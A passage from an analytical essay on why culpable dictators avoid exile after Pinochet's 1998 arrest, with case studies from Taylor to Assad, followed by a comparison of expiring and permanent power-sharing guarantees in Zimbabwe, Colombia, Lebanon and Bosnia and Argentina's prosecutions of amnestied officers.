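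Three rulers who went into exile during the Cold War had little reason to doubt that their hosts would protect them. Idi Amin, whose regime killed several hundred thousand Ugandans, fled in 1979 as Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles closed in on Kampala. He went to Libya and then to Saudi Arabia, where he lived comfortably until he died in 2003. In 1986 the United States flew Ferdinand Marcos to Hawaii to avert a crackdown on Filipinos protesting against a rigged election. That year French and American diplomats also persuaded Jean-Claude Duvalier to leave Haiti for the French Riviera.

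Albertus and Menaldo count Marcos among the rulers who were punished, but he never went to prison in the Philippines. Instead, prosecutors in the United States, his host country, charged him with racketeering in 1988, a year before he died.

Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2017), in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, found that 52 countries had hosted at least one exiled dictator since 1946. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Argentina and France had each taken at least five. Rulers from developing countries very often went to the former colonial power. Otherwise they tended to avoid democracies, unless the democracy was a major power and an ally.

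Hosts gain most when the ruler departs. They end a crisis in an allied or neighbouring country, and during the Cold War a superpower also had reason to look after its clients. Once in exile, as Krcmaric points out, a former ruler has little to offer. Because the host is then indifferent to the ruler, its promise of protection is believable while nobody is pressing for a trial, but it has little reason to resist when somebody does.

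The opposition has to worry that the ruler will come back. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *I'll Be Back?*, argue that exiled leaders can destabilise their home countries, and Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition* reports a study that links their presence abroad to more civil conflict, coups and mass protest at home. Yukawa (2025) found that most exiled leaders eventually returned and resumed power. Amin tried to return to Uganda in 1989 but reached only Zaire, whose government sent him back. Duvalier returned to Haiti in 2011 but did not regain power.

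### What changed in 1998

In a 2014 draft, Krcmaric tested whether the threat of foreign trials had changed who goes into exile. Each observation is one leader in one year. He took the leaders from Archigos, a dataset that identifies each country's effective ruler and records what happened to them after they left office. Archigos ended in 2004, so Krcmaric extended it to 2010 by the same rules.

He classed a leader as "culpable" if, during that leader's rule, state agents intentionally killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a single group in a sustained period of violence. The label applies from the year the killing began until the leader left office. Ahmed Sékou Touré, for example, ruled Guinea from 1958 to 1984 and counts as culpable from 1960.

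Krcmaric divided the data at 1998, when Pinochet was arrested in London, because he expected the arrest to have taught other rulers that exile was no longer safe. For each period, he estimated how culpability affected a ruler's chance of going into exile in a given year. He controlled for the intensity of armed conflict, the number of attempted revolutions, how closely the country voted with the West at the United Nations, and whether it was a democracy. He also estimated how culpability affected the chance that a civil war would end, treating each pairing of a government and a rebel group as a separate conflict.

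| | 1960–1997 | 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-years | 5,257 | 2,224 |
| Effect of culpability on exile (standard error) | −0.07 (0.27) | −2.10 (0.85) |
| Government–rebel pairs | 268 | 94 |
| Effect of culpability on a war ending (standard error) | −0.23 (0.17) | −0.65 (0.26) |

In the earlier period, culpability made no detectable difference to whether leaders went into exile. In the later period, culpable leaders were more than seven times less likely than others to go into exile, according to the draft's estimates. The published article, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018), gives a figure of about six times. Leaders without mass killings on their record went into exile about as often as before, which suggests that the change was specific to culpable leaders.

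He also ran a test that finds the sharpest break in the whole series without a date chosen in advance. For culpable leaders, it identified 1997, the last year before Pinochet's arrest. To check whether the end of the Cold War explained the result, he repeated the earlier analysis for 1989 to 1997 alone, and culpability still made no significant difference.

### How much weight the exile figures can bear

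The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The draft's standard error is so large that the odds of exile for culpable leaders could plausibly be one and a half to more than forty times lower than for others. Exile is rare in any year, and very few culpable leaders chose it after 1998. *The Mechanism*, a chapter of Krcmaric's later book, describes Liberia's Charles Taylor as one of those few. Recoding one or two such leaders could change the estimate considerably.

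The measure also counts a leader who refuses exile and fights on the same as one who is never in danger of losing office. Krcmaric's controls for war and revolt reduce this problem. But if culpable leaders after 1998 were more secure in office than their predecessors, fewer of them would have needed a refuge, regardless of whether they feared foreign courts.

The cause of the break is uncertain too. In 1998, governments also adopted the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. Krcmaric's draft gives this little weight because the Court could not try crimes committed before 2002 and has no police. In a later summary, *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, he cites both events as reasons 1998 was a turning point. Yearly exile rates can hardly separate the effects of two events a few months apart.

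Krcmaric considered whether only unusually reckless rulers still commit mass killings when they know that courts may pursue them. If so, recklessness rather than fear of trial might explain why they stay and fight. He found no sign of this, but with so few exiles his test might have missed a moderate effect.

### Longer wars and fewer atrocities

Culpable rulers who cannot leave safely can be expected to fight on in wars they are likely to lose. Krcmaric estimates that after 1998, civil wars against culpable leaders were about half as likely to end at any given time as those against other leaders. He found no significant relationship between culpability and the length of wars before 1998.

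However, the evidence that 1998 made a difference is weak. Culpable leaders' wars also tended to last longer in the earlier period, though by a smaller margin. The difference between the two estimates is about 1.3 times its standard error if the samples are treated as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The wars themselves may also differ, since a government that has massacred civilians may face enemies who are less willing to settle.

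Fear of losing the exile option should also discourage rulers from committing atrocities. In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), Krcmaric estimated that leaders were about five times less likely to begin mass atrocities after 1998 than before. The courts probably explain some of this decline, but this comparison cannot establish how much, because much else had changed, including the end of superpower support for many brutal governments.

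Krcmaric (2020) concludes in *The Justice Dilemma* that international courts deter atrocities by making exile unsafe for rulers who commit them, but that unsafe exile also gives those rulers a reason to keep fighting. A government that offers such a ruler safe exile may shorten the current war but make future rulers less afraid to commit atrocities. A reviewer in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2021) concluded that officials who use international justice to prevent atrocities should expect longer, though possibly less violent, civil wars. Krcmaric's figures do not show whether the threat of prosecution saves lives overall.

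### Nigeria's promise to Charles Taylor

Charles Taylor's forces committed widespread atrocities in Liberia and neighbouring Sierra Leone. By mid-2003 rebels were attacking his capital, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the United Nations had helped set up, had made public its indictment of him. He agreed to give up power in return for exile in Nigeria. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, said publicly that he would not hand Taylor to an international court.

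Human rights groups and powerful Western states, some of which had helped arrange the deal, pressed Nigeria to hand over Taylor. President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria did so. In March 2006 Liberia's newly elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked for Taylor's return, which allowed Obasanjo to say he was sending him back to his own country. Taylor fled his Nigerian villa, but border guards caught him within days. The Special Court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

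Nigeria got what it wanted from the bargain once Charles Taylor left Liberia and the war wound down. After that, keeping him brought only drawbacks, so Nigeria faced a commitment problem of its own. Krcmaric contrasts such hosts with rulers still in office, who will bear almost any pressure because their own survival is at stake. Sudan's Omar al-Bashir, for example, remained president for ten years after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest in 2009, despite sanctions.

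Taylor may still have chosen sensibly, since his alternative in 2003 was probably capture or death, and exile gave him more than two years of freedom. The handover mattered more to later rulers, who could see that neither the host's public promise nor Western governments' involvement had protected him.

### Jammeh's assurances

Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election on 1 December 2016 and refused to leave office. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) threatened to remove him by force. On 21 January 2017 he flew to Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that had not joined the International Criminal Court.

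In a joint statement, ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations pledged to respect Jammeh's "security and rights" and promised that no country would be punished for offering him "African hospitality". Taylor's deal had relied on the host to withstand outside pressure. The second promise addressed this weakness by committing some of the most likely sources of pressure not to apply it.

The promise to Jammeh could not bind the courts of other countries or a later Gambian government. ECOWAS has since changed course, and in December 2024 its leaders approved a special court for crimes committed under his rule. He was then still in Equatorial Guinea, which had kept its word for almost eight years. President Teodoro Obiang had been in power there since 1979, and a successor might be less willing to let Jammeh stay.

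Jammeh's departure does not contradict Krcmaric's finding, because he would not count as culpable in the data. A Gambian truth commission attributed roughly 240 to 250 deaths to Jammeh and his accomplices, far below the threshold of 1,000. However, rulers below the threshold may still fear prosecution, because prosecutors can charge them over far fewer deaths.

### Saleh, who stayed

Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, was badly burned by a bomb in his palace in June 2011, during mass protests against his rule. He spent more than three months in Saudi Arabia for treatment. His opponents wanted him to stay there, but the Saudis let him go home in September. In November he signed a plan, sponsored by the Gulf monarchies, to hand power to his deputy, Abd Rabbu Mansour Hadi. In January 2012 parliament gave Saleh complete immunity from prosecution and protected his aides from trial for politically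 motivated acts.

The deal did not require Saleh to leave the country or politics. He remained head of his party, which held half the posts in the new cabinet, and his son commanded the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of the army. Hadi removed Saleh's relatives from their commands over the next year or so, but many officers stayed loyal to the family. In September 2014 units loyal to Saleh helped the Houthis, a rebel movement he had fought as president, take the capital. He was their ally in the civil war that followed until December 2017, when he turned against them and they killed him within days.

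No Yemeni court tried Saleh, so the immunity held. He broke the deal himself, and the immunity law set no penalty for that. Exile would have made it harder for him to rebuild his alliances, though Good Authority's evidence on exiled leaders suggests that it might not have stopped him. The removal of his relatives may also have persuaded him that his remaining influence would not last. If so, he acted much like the generals in Fearon and Francois's model who expect consolidation.

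### How the Court limits an offer

The International Criminal Court affects exile deals mainly through its roughly 120 members. A member has to arrest and surrender anyone the Court has issued a warrant for, so it cannot lawfully promise to shelter him. The Rome Statute also does not oblige the Court to respect an amnesty or an exile agreement made by others. The United Nations Security Council can suspend a case for only twelve months at a time, so a ruler would need a majority of the Council, with no veto, to renew that protection every year.

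A ruler has reason to worry even if the Court has not charged him. Prosecutors can open a case after he has given up his army, and governments that promised to leave him alone can change their minds. Mediators therefore cannot solve the problem simply by delaying an indictment until he has gone. Krcmaric cites research that found dictatorships are less likely to democratise when neighbouring countries put more former officials on trial.

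The political scientist Michael Gilligan reached a more optimistic conclusion in a 2006 model, in which the Court deters some atrocities without prolonging anyone's reign. Some rulers would rather be imprisoned in The Hague than face the consequences of staying at home. If hosts recognise such a ruler and refuse him asylum, he will surrender to the Court. Hosts can still offer asylum to rulers who would otherwise fight. Krcmaric objects that this works only if sheltering a wanted man does the host no harm, and Taylor's case shows that it can. He adds that, when he wrote, no head of state had surrendered voluntarily to an international tribunal.

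Libya's Muammar Gaddafi is the usual example of a ruler whom the International Criminal Court cornered. The Security Council referred Libya to the Court in early 2011, and the Court issued a warrant for his arrest that June. Several states offered him sanctuary, but he fought until rebels killed him in October. Krcmaric contrasts him with Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had used less force against protesters and fled to Saudi Arabia in January 2011. But key figures in Ben Ali's regime had deserted him, while Gaddafi still had troops willing to fight. Their different chances of winning might explain their choices, even without the Court's involvement.

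Membership in the International Criminal Court has reduced the number of attractive destinations. Of the five countries that hosted the most dictators, the United Kingdom, Argentina and France have joined the Court, while the United States and Russia have not. Saudi Arabia and Equatorial Guinea are also outside it. A host outside the Court has no treaty duty to surrender an exiled dictator, so it can lawfully promise protection. Other governments can still pressure a host to break its promise, as they pressured Nigeria.

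### Assad in Moscow

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria for Moscow on 8 December 2024, as rebels took Damascus after nearly fourteen years of civil war. *All the Toppled Authoritarian Dictators Russia Gave Asylum to Over the Years*, from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet hostile to Russia, says he had reportedly negotiated his resignation and a peaceful transfer of power. The Guardian's *In Moscow, obscurity and irrelevance await Assads* (2024) describes a secret flight with the transponder switched off, and cites a Bloomberg report that he needed some persuading. By then he had little left to exchange for safety, so his departure was closer to a rescue than to a negotiated transition.

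Assad's long refusal to leave fits Krcmaric's theory. His regime had killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Dirsus (2024) argues in *Bashar al-Assad will find no peace in Moscow* that such leaders usually fight to keep power because they can find almost nowhere safe to hide. But Russia's intervention in 2015 also rescued Assad from what looked like defeat, and with Russian air power behind him he might have stayed even if exile had been safe.

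When Bashar al-Assad's army collapsed in 2024, he had almost no chance of winning, and even a doubtful refuge became better than staying. In Krcmaric's data he would count as a culpable leader who went into exile after 1998, an exception to the pattern that such leaders have become less likely to do so. One exception does not refute a finding about relative frequency, though in a group this small it would reduce the estimated gap.

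The choice of Moscow fits Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch's findings about destinations, since Russia is an authoritarian ally that is not a member of the Court. The Court probably mattered little in this case. Syria had not joined it, and Russia and China vetoed a Security Council referral in 2014, so it had no general power to try Assad. National courts were the likelier threat, and French judges had issued a warrant for his arrest in 2023.

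Western governments have much less influence over Russia than they had over Nigeria. Since 2023 the Court has also had a warrant out for Vladimir Putin, who would not want to set a precedent for sending a head of state to trial. The main pressure on Russia may come from Syria. Russia had supplied its Mediterranean ships from the naval base at Tartus, and New Lines Magazine's *With Assad in Moscow, Putin Scrambles to Save Face* predicted that Russia would struggle to continue its operations in Africa without the base. By June 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Honour among thieves* (2025), Russia was negotiating with the new Syrian leadership, and its main concern was its military presence in Syria.

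The Center for Victims of Torture, an advocacy group, asks whether Putin might value the naval base at Tartus more than Assad. It says that former patrons gave up Taylor, Chad's Hissène Habré and Serbia's Slobodan Milošević, but Milošević does not fit because he never went into exile and his own country's government sent him to The Hague. Habré is a closer parallel, because Senegal sheltered him for more than twenty years before trying him. However, Russia has taken in other fallen allies, and trading Assad for a base would show rulers who still depend on Moscow that its protection is unreliable.

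## Expiry dates, and temporary formulas that became permanent

The drafters of a power-sharing deal can decide in advance how a guarantee will end. They can add a sunset clause, as in South Africa and Indonesia, or let the guarantee run until its beneficiaries agree to end it, as with the Myanmar army's seats in parliament. A sunset clause means that the beneficiaries have to find the votes to keep the guarantee, instead of their opponents having to find the votes to remove it.

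The two kinds are also written differently. South Africa's negotiators set an end date of 30 April 1999. Bosnia's constitution says that the upper house "shall comprise 15 Delegates", five from each of three peoples, and gives no end date. Changing that rule requires an amendment that the upper house itself must pass. Zimbabwe's drafters put dates on the amendment rule instead of the guarantee, and Lebanon's called their arrangement transitional but gave no date.

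| Guarantee | How the text ends it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe: 20 white seats | Unanimous vote needed to change them for seven years, then 70 of 100 | Abolished in 1987 |
| Zimbabwe: land clause | Unanimous vote needed for ten years, then the usual majority | Weakened from 1990 |
| Colombia: alternating presidency | Ends in 1974 | Ended in 1974 |
| Colombia: equal shares of government posts | Ends in 1974, later moved to 1978 | A looser duty to share lasted until 1991 |
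| Lebanon: shares for religious communities | "Transitional", with no date | Still in force |
| Bosnia: seats and vetoes for three peoples | No ending | Still in force |

### Zimbabwe: a date on the lock

In late 1979 Britain hosted talks at Lancaster House in London between the government of Rhodesia, in which whites still held much of the power, and the guerrilla movements fighting it. Whites made up about 3 per cent of the population, but the settlement gave them 20 of the 100 seats in the new House of Assembly, filled by a separate roll of white, Asian and mixed-race voters. Under the settlement, the government could compulsorily purchase only under-used farmland for resettlement, and had to pay adequate compensation promptly, in money the owner could send abroad.

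Most amendments to Zimbabwe's constitution needed 70 votes in the 100-member House. Changes to the white seats required a unanimous vote for the first seven years after independence in April 1980, and changes to the bill of rights, which contained the land clause, required one for the first ten. During those periods, a single white member could have blocked a change. Afterward, the 20 white members were too few to block one on their own, since that took 31 votes. They also could not expect to hold the balance on ordinary laws, because Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU, won 57 seats in the first election.

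The settlement also set a shorter deadline. According to Politicsweb's *Zimbabwe's founding constitution*, people who would have qualified for registration as citizens of Rhodesia had five years to claim citizenship of the new state.

In 1985 Ian Smith, the former white prime minister, led his party to 15 of the 20 white seats, and Mugabe angrily promised to abolish them. He waited until the seven years had run out. The sixth amendment removed the seats on 21 September 1987, according to the list of amendments in *The Constitution of Zimbabwe*. The remaining 80 members then chose 20 replacements to serve until the next election. ZANU nominated all of them, and eleven were white, so whites still sat in parliament but owed their places to the ruling party.

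Zimbabwe's parliament amended the land clause in late 1990, eight months after its protection ended. The government was no longer limited to taking under-used land, and it owed "fair" compensation within a reasonable time. Large-scale seizures began only in 2000, after voters had rejected a new constitution and the ruling party faced its first strong challenger in years. That April, another amendment made Britain responsible for paying for the land itself and left Zimbabwe liable only for improvements such as buildings. The expiry of the guarantee allowed the government to change the rules with its own votes, but it does not explain why the seizures came when they did.

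The ten years still helped white landowners, who could sell their property or emigrate while the law protected them. The white population fell by more than half between independence and the 1992 census. Once the ten years ended, the ruling party was large enough to vote away any protection left for those who stayed. A longer guarantee would have helped them more only if the government had respected it.

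### Colombia: parties that moved their own deadline

Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties had fought an undeclared civil war, known as *la Violencia*, since the 1940s. It killed perhaps 200,000 people. In 1953 General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla seized power. Four years later the two parties united against him, the army withdrew its support, and a military junta governed for a year while the parties prepared to take over. According to the US Library of Congress's Country Studies handbooks, voters overwhelmingly ratified the parties' agreements in a plebiscite in December 1957. Duque Daza (2021) treats that vote as the source of the coalition's popular legitimacy.

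Under the resulting National Front, Liberals and Conservatives took turns in the presidency for four terms from 1958 and split the cabinet, Congress, the courts and the civil service equally. Congress also needed two-thirds majorities, so in an evenly split chamber of 100, a party that voted as a bloc still had to win over 17 of its rivals. No third party could hold a seat under its own name.

Alternation ended on time in 1974, when the parties ran against each other and the Liberal Alfonso López Michelsen won easily. Equal sharing of appointed posts continued until 1978, because the parties had agreed in 1968 to wind the system down in stages. After that, the president had to give the second-largest party an "adequate and equitable" share of posts, with no end date. Presidents of both parties kept forming joint cabinets until 1986, when the Conservatives turned down the three ministries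 President Virgilio Barco offered. The constitution of 1991 dropped the power-sharing requirement.

South Africa's sunset clause held because the National Party could not have extended its cabinet seats without the ANC's votes. In Colombia the beneficiaries were the two parties that held the seats in Congress, so they could change the deadline whenever they agreed. They stopped alternating the presidency on schedule but kept dividing appointed jobs between them for longer, which mattered to many more of their supporters.

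The National Front achieved what its founders most wanted, which was to stop Liberals and Conservatives from killing each other, and the killing did not resume when the formula ended. But it left everyone else with few legal routes to power. In 1970, when it was the Conservatives' turn to hold the presidency, Rojas Pinilla ran as a dissident Conservative and narrowly lost, in a count his supporters believed was fraudulent. The guerrilla group M-19 took its name from the date of that election, 19 April. After it disarmed, its delegates helped write the 1991 constitution alongside Liberals and Conservatives. Other guerrillas fought for other reasons, including land, so the closed elections can explain only part of the violence that followed.

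### Lebanon's "transitional" article

Article 95 of Lebanon's 1926 constitution, written under French rule, gave the country's religious communities fair shares of public jobs and cabinet posts "à titre transitoire", on a transitional basis. *Article 95 de la Constitution* (Bou Sreih, 2020) notes that the article is among the constitution's final and transitional provisions, and that parliament has amended it twice, in 1943 and 1990. The drafters did not say what would end the transition. In 2010, 84 years after the constitution was adopted, the Law Library of Congress's *Lebanon* described representation of the communities as its "main feature".

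At independence in 1943, Lebanon's Maronite Christian president and Sunni Muslim prime minister made an unwritten agreement, the National Pact. It reserved the presidency for a Maronite and the premiership for a Sunni, and by custom the speakership went to a Shia. Parliament had six Christians for every five Muslims, so its size was always a multiple of eleven. The ratio reflected the 1932 census, which found a small Christian majority. No government has held a census since, partly because a new count could undermine the shares.

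By the 1970s Muslims were probably a majority, and the ratio was one of the grievances behind the civil war that broke out in 1975. Early in the war, the president proposed equal numbers of Christians and Muslims, but the parties accepted this only in 1989, at Taif in Saudi Arabia. The old parliament had 99 seats, 54 for Christians and 45 for Muslims. The Taif Agreement raised the total to 108 and split it equally, so Muslims gained nine seats and Christians lost none. Lebanon's next electoral law increased the total to 128, or 64 each. Taif also moved much of the president's power to the cabinet.

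The 1990 amendment turned Article 95 into a plan for ending sectarian shares. Parliament, once elected on the basis of equality, was to take measures to abolish political sectarianism by stages. The president would chair a national committee, including the speaker, the prime minister and prominent public figures, to propose and supervise these measures. In the meantime, the communities would share the cabinet fairly and divide the most senior civil service posts equally, while merit would decide other appointments. After the first non-sectarian election, a new senate would represent the communities on major questions.

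Parliament met the condition in 1992, but the committee has never done its work. The article gave the job to the people with the most to lose, since the committee's three official members hold their offices because of their religion and its chairman holds the one that Christians value most. The article also set no deadline for forming the committee, no penalty for failing to form it, and no default if it produced nothing. When the speaker, Nabih Berri, called for the committee in 2009, Christian politicians and the Maronite patriarch objected. Christians had an obvious reason to refuse, because they hold half the seats but are now probably about a third of the population.

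On paper, ending the shares in parliament does not require a constitutional amendment, because Article 24 divides the seats only until parliament passes a non-sectarian electoral law. No such law has come close to passing. Even the part of the plan that was supposed to take effect at once has met resistance. In the late 2010s Christian politicians held up the appointment of candidates who had passed civil service exams, including forest guards, because most of them were Muslims.

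*The Lebanese constitution*, an article in the Beirut newspaper Annahar, compares the temporary shares to positive discrimination, but acknowledges that the "transitional phase" has lasted more than three decades. Positive discrimination usually helps a disadvantaged group, whereas each of Lebanon's larger communities has shares, which its leaders control.

### Bosnia's seats and vetoes

The Dayton Agreement ended nearly four years of war in Bosnia in 1995, and the country's constitution is one of its annexes. It names Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims), Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and calls everyone else "Others". It also divides the country into two "entities", the mainly Bosniac and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. The relevant articles, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), protect the three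 peoples in several ways:

- **The presidency** has three members. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniac and a Croat, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb.
- **The presidency veto** lets an outvoted member declare, within three days, that a decision would destroy a vital interest of his entity. The decision fails if two-thirds of his own side's legislators confirm this within ten days.
- **The House of Peoples**, the upper house, has five Bosniacs and five Croats from the Federation and five Serbs from Republika Srpska. All laws need its approval.
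- **The vital-interest veto** lets a majority of any people's delegates object to a proposal. It then needs a majority of each of the three groups to pass.
- **The entity veto**, which applies in both houses, defeats a proposal if two-thirds of the members from either entity vote against it.

Three delegates can therefore invoke the vital-interest veto, and four of the five Serbs can use the entity veto. Stopping the house from meeting is even easier, because a quorum requires at least three delegates from each people. After the 2022 election the SNSD, the party of the Serb leader Milorad Dodik, held three of the Serb seats. If its delegates walk out, only two Serbs remain and the house has no quorum, so one party with three of fifteen seats can halt legislation for the whole country. The other delegates can challenge a vital-interest veto in the Constitutional Court, but they have no comparable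 way to challenge a walkout.

The SNSD has used its seats this way. According to the October report of the Office of the High Representative (OHR), which oversees the civilian side of the peace agreement, SNSD delegates, alone or with those of the main Croat party, the HDZ, walked out of the upper house and stopped bills that the lower house had already supported (summarised in RTV Slon's *OHR upozorava*, 2026). The 2026 state budget passed in late July, almost eight months late.

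Some of Dayton's drafters intended its power-sharing rules to be temporary, though the constitution contains no end date. Gro Nystuen, a lawyer who worked on the negotiations, wrote that the mediators knew the rules probably conflicted with human rights and wanted to allow for their removal. They therefore gave the European Convention on Human Rights "priority over all other law" in Bosnia, relying on judges to remove the rules if politicians did not. But Bosnia's Constitutional Court held in 2006 that the Convention could not override the constitution, because the Convention owed its force in Bosnia to the constitution.

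Schools in which Croat and Bosniac pupils share a building but follow separate curricula also began in the same period as a temporary measure, to help refugees return home, and they still operate. According to East Journal's *BOSNIA* (2026), the system shrank by four schools in 2025–26 only because falling numbers of children forced the Croat ones to close.

### What the Strasbourg court decided

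Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish, so neither could stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples without claiming to belong to one of the three peoples. In *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found this to be unlawful discrimination, with one of the seventeen judges dissenting on the presidency. The Court accepted that the rules had served to end a brutal war and that Bosnia need not give up power-sharing. But it thought the country had changed since 1995 and could share power without excluding everyone else.

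Later judgments extended the ruling to people who declined to declare any ethnicity, and to members of the three peoples who lived outside the entity that elected their member of the presidency. In the 2013 census, about 130,000 people were Others, some 200,000 Bosniacs and Croats lived in Republika Srpska, and about 55,000 Serbs lived in the Federation. Together they were roughly one in nine of the population. None of them could stand for the presidency both where they lived and under their own identity.

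Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser from Sarajevo, challenged the same rules, but as a voter. Someone registered in the Federation can vote for a Bosniac or a Croat but not for a Serb, and has no say over the Serb delegates in the upper house. In August 2023 a seven-judge chamber ruled in his favour by six votes to one. If that judgment had stood, almost any Bosnian voter could have made the same complaint.

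The Court's Grand Chamber, its highest panel, dismissed his case in June 2025 without deciding whether the rules were discriminatory. It held that he had abused the process by making insulting accusations against the Court's then president and others, and by giving misleading information about his ethnicity. It also held that he was not a victim, because he was attacking Bosnia's political system in general and had not shown that it harmed him directly as a voter. Writing on Verfassungsblog (2025), Joseph Marko, who had represented Kovačević, objected that the decision in effect annulled an existing ruling on the merits. He was not neutral, but he is right that the 2023 ruling no longer helps anyone. Strasbourg Observers (2025) notes that the case depended on the distinction between the right to stand for election and the right to vote. The 2009 judgment protects the right to stand, and Bosnia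 still has to comply with it.

It has not done so. East Journal lists failed attempts at constitutional reform in 2006, 2009, 2012–14 and 2021–22. The Council of Ministers appointed another working group in 2025 and wanted proposals by February 2026. The group had met twice by the time a Council of Europe body reported on it. In October 2026 its chairman, the justice minister Davor Bunoza, told Faktor's *Radna grupa za izmjene Ustava i Izbornog zakona BiH zaključuje posao* that summer, holidays and the election campaign had kept it from meeting. The group had two proposals, one based on equal citizens and the other on the constituent peoples, and he thought agreement unlikely. *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), a summary by the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), found genuine competition in that month's general election but a system still "constrained by discrimination".

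### How a formula locks itself in

The process starts with the parties. If the law reserves offices for communities, politicians gain most by becoming the leading representative of one community. A party that appeals to everybody has to win the same reserved seats against rivals who tell voters it will not defend them. In Bosnia, this pattern extends to the lower house, where ethnic parties dominate even though candidates face no ethnic requirement.

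Voters then have reason to follow. A Croat who dislikes the HDZ may still vote for it if she expects Bosniacs and Serbs to back their own hard-liners, since a moderate seems a poor defence against them. Jobs give voters another reason to back the parties that hold the shares, because those parties also hand out many public jobs. Other voters stay at home. Turnout in Bosnia fell from 50.4 per cent in 2022 to 42.0 per cent in October 2026, and *The Bosnian Political Carousel* (Fajtova 2026) attributes the fall to resignation. Low turnout probably helps the established parties, whose supporters include people who owe them a job.

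The last step is legal, because amending Bosnia's constitution takes two-thirds of the lower house and the consent of the House of Peoples, where the vetoes apply. The formula can therefore end only if the parties that won office through it vote to abolish it. Self-interest is enough to make them refuse, but a politician who sincerely wants to protect his community also has a good reason to refuse, since without the veto he can no longer enforce whatever the majority promised him for giving it up. Outgoing rulers face the same commitment problem before they leave office, and a guarantee without an end date postpones it until someone asks the beneficiaries to give up the guarantee.

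Bosnia's three nationalist parties won more than four-fifths of the seats in parliament in 1990, five years before Dayton, so the Dayton formula preserved ethnic voting more than it created it. Voters also do not always choose nationalists. In 2026 Denis Bećirović, a moderate Social Democrat, led the count for the Bosniac seat in the presidency, while nationalists led for the other two, according to news.at's *Nationalisten führen bei Wahlen in Bosnien-Herzegowina*. The 2006 reform, the most promising so far, won 26 of the 28 votes it needed in the lower house. Some Bosniac politicians voted against it because they thought it left the entities too strong, and so helped to keep a formula they wanted gone.

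Colombia's formula stayed temporary because it had an end date, but also because its beneficiaries were political parties. Liberals could leave their party, and factions within each party were already competing for votes. People find it much harder to change their religion or ethnic group, and a census or birth certificate may record these identities.

### Whether the formulas still keep the peace

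The main defence of these formulas is that they last because people still need them. Judge Giovanni Bonello, the only judge to vote against both findings in 2009, wrote in his *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bonello* that the judgment had "divorced Bosnia and Herzegovina from the realities of its own recent past". He did not dispute that barring Roma and Jews from office was wrong. But he doubted that judges in Strasbourg could know that the balance among the three peoples was no longer needed, and thought that a mistake might lead to another war.

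The record partly supports him. Bosnia has had no war since 1995, despite repeated threats of secession. OHR's *69th report of the high representative for implementation of the peace agreement* observes that disputes, some dating from the 1990s, "remain confined to the political sphere", but also that continuing disagreement over Dayton is slowly dismantling the institutions the agreement created. Foreign troops complicate the comparison. NATO sent about 60,000 in 1995 and a much smaller European force is still there, so Bosnia's formula has never been tested without them. Syria's army likewise stayed in Lebanon until 2005.

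Lebanon also shows that a fixed formula can contribute to a war. The six-to-five ratio survived a short civil conflict in 1958, but by 1975 it no longer matched the population, and its beneficiaries agreed to equality only after fourteen years of fighting. If the shares could have changed with the population, one cause of the war would have been weaker. This is a reason to prefer adjustable formulas, though any rule for adjusting them would need the census that Lebanese leaders avoid.

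The 2009 judgment helps separate the two explanations. Bosnia could open the presidency and the upper house to Others while leaving every veto in place, and the Court had said that power-sharing could continue. If fear of war were the only obstacle, a change that small should have been possible in seventeen years. The lack of reform is better evidence for lock-in than for danger, but the parties still have something at stake. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat in the presidency four times with the help of many Bosniac votes, and the HDZ does not regard him as a representative of Croats. It expects to lose the seat more often if candidates no longer have to declare a people. It has therefore used the reform talks to seek tighter Croat control over who represents Croats, which would move Bosnia further from the judgment the talks were supposed to carry out.

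## Prosecuting leaders who had been given guarantees

Unlike Bosnia's constituent peoples, a retired dictator usually cannot veto changes to his own guarantees. His safety depends on a law that judges, legislators or foreign governments may later set aside. Uruguay's courts convicted two former heads of state while the country's amnesty law was still in force. Other countries removed the protection by different legal routes after eight to thirty years.

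### Argentina's annulled laws

Argentina tried its officers before it gave them legal protection. In 1985 a court convicted five members of the juntas that had ruled from 1976 to 1983, and prosecutors moved on to the officers below them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Argentina*, the trials provoked a violent military backlash, and President Raúl Alfonsín rushed two laws through Congress to appease the army. The "full stop" law of December 1986 gave prosecutors 60 days to open new cases. They still charged many officers, so in June 1987 the "due obedience" law gave automatic immunity to everyone except top commanders. It made exceptions for rape and for stealing the babies of women who had disappeared. The Supreme Court upheld it 17 days later. Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, pardoned the convicted commanders in 1990.

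Congress repealed these laws in 1998, but the repeal did not reopen the cases. An accused person in Argentina can claim the most lenient criminal law in force since the offence, so the officers kept their immunity for past crimes. Annulment goes further because it treats a law as if it had never had any effect.

In March 2001 a federal judge, Gabriel Cavallo, held both laws unconstitutional in the case of two police agents accused of torturing and disappearing a couple in 1978. Congress annulled the laws in August 2003. This reopened several major cases, but as the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Simón case* explains, nobody could be sure that the Supreme Court would agree. It did so in June 2005, by seven votes to one, overruling its own 1987 decision and relying on a 2001 judgment in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had denied any legal effect to Peru's amnesties. The Supreme Court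 voided the first of the pardons in 2007, and Jorge Videla, who had led the first junta, died in prison in 2013.

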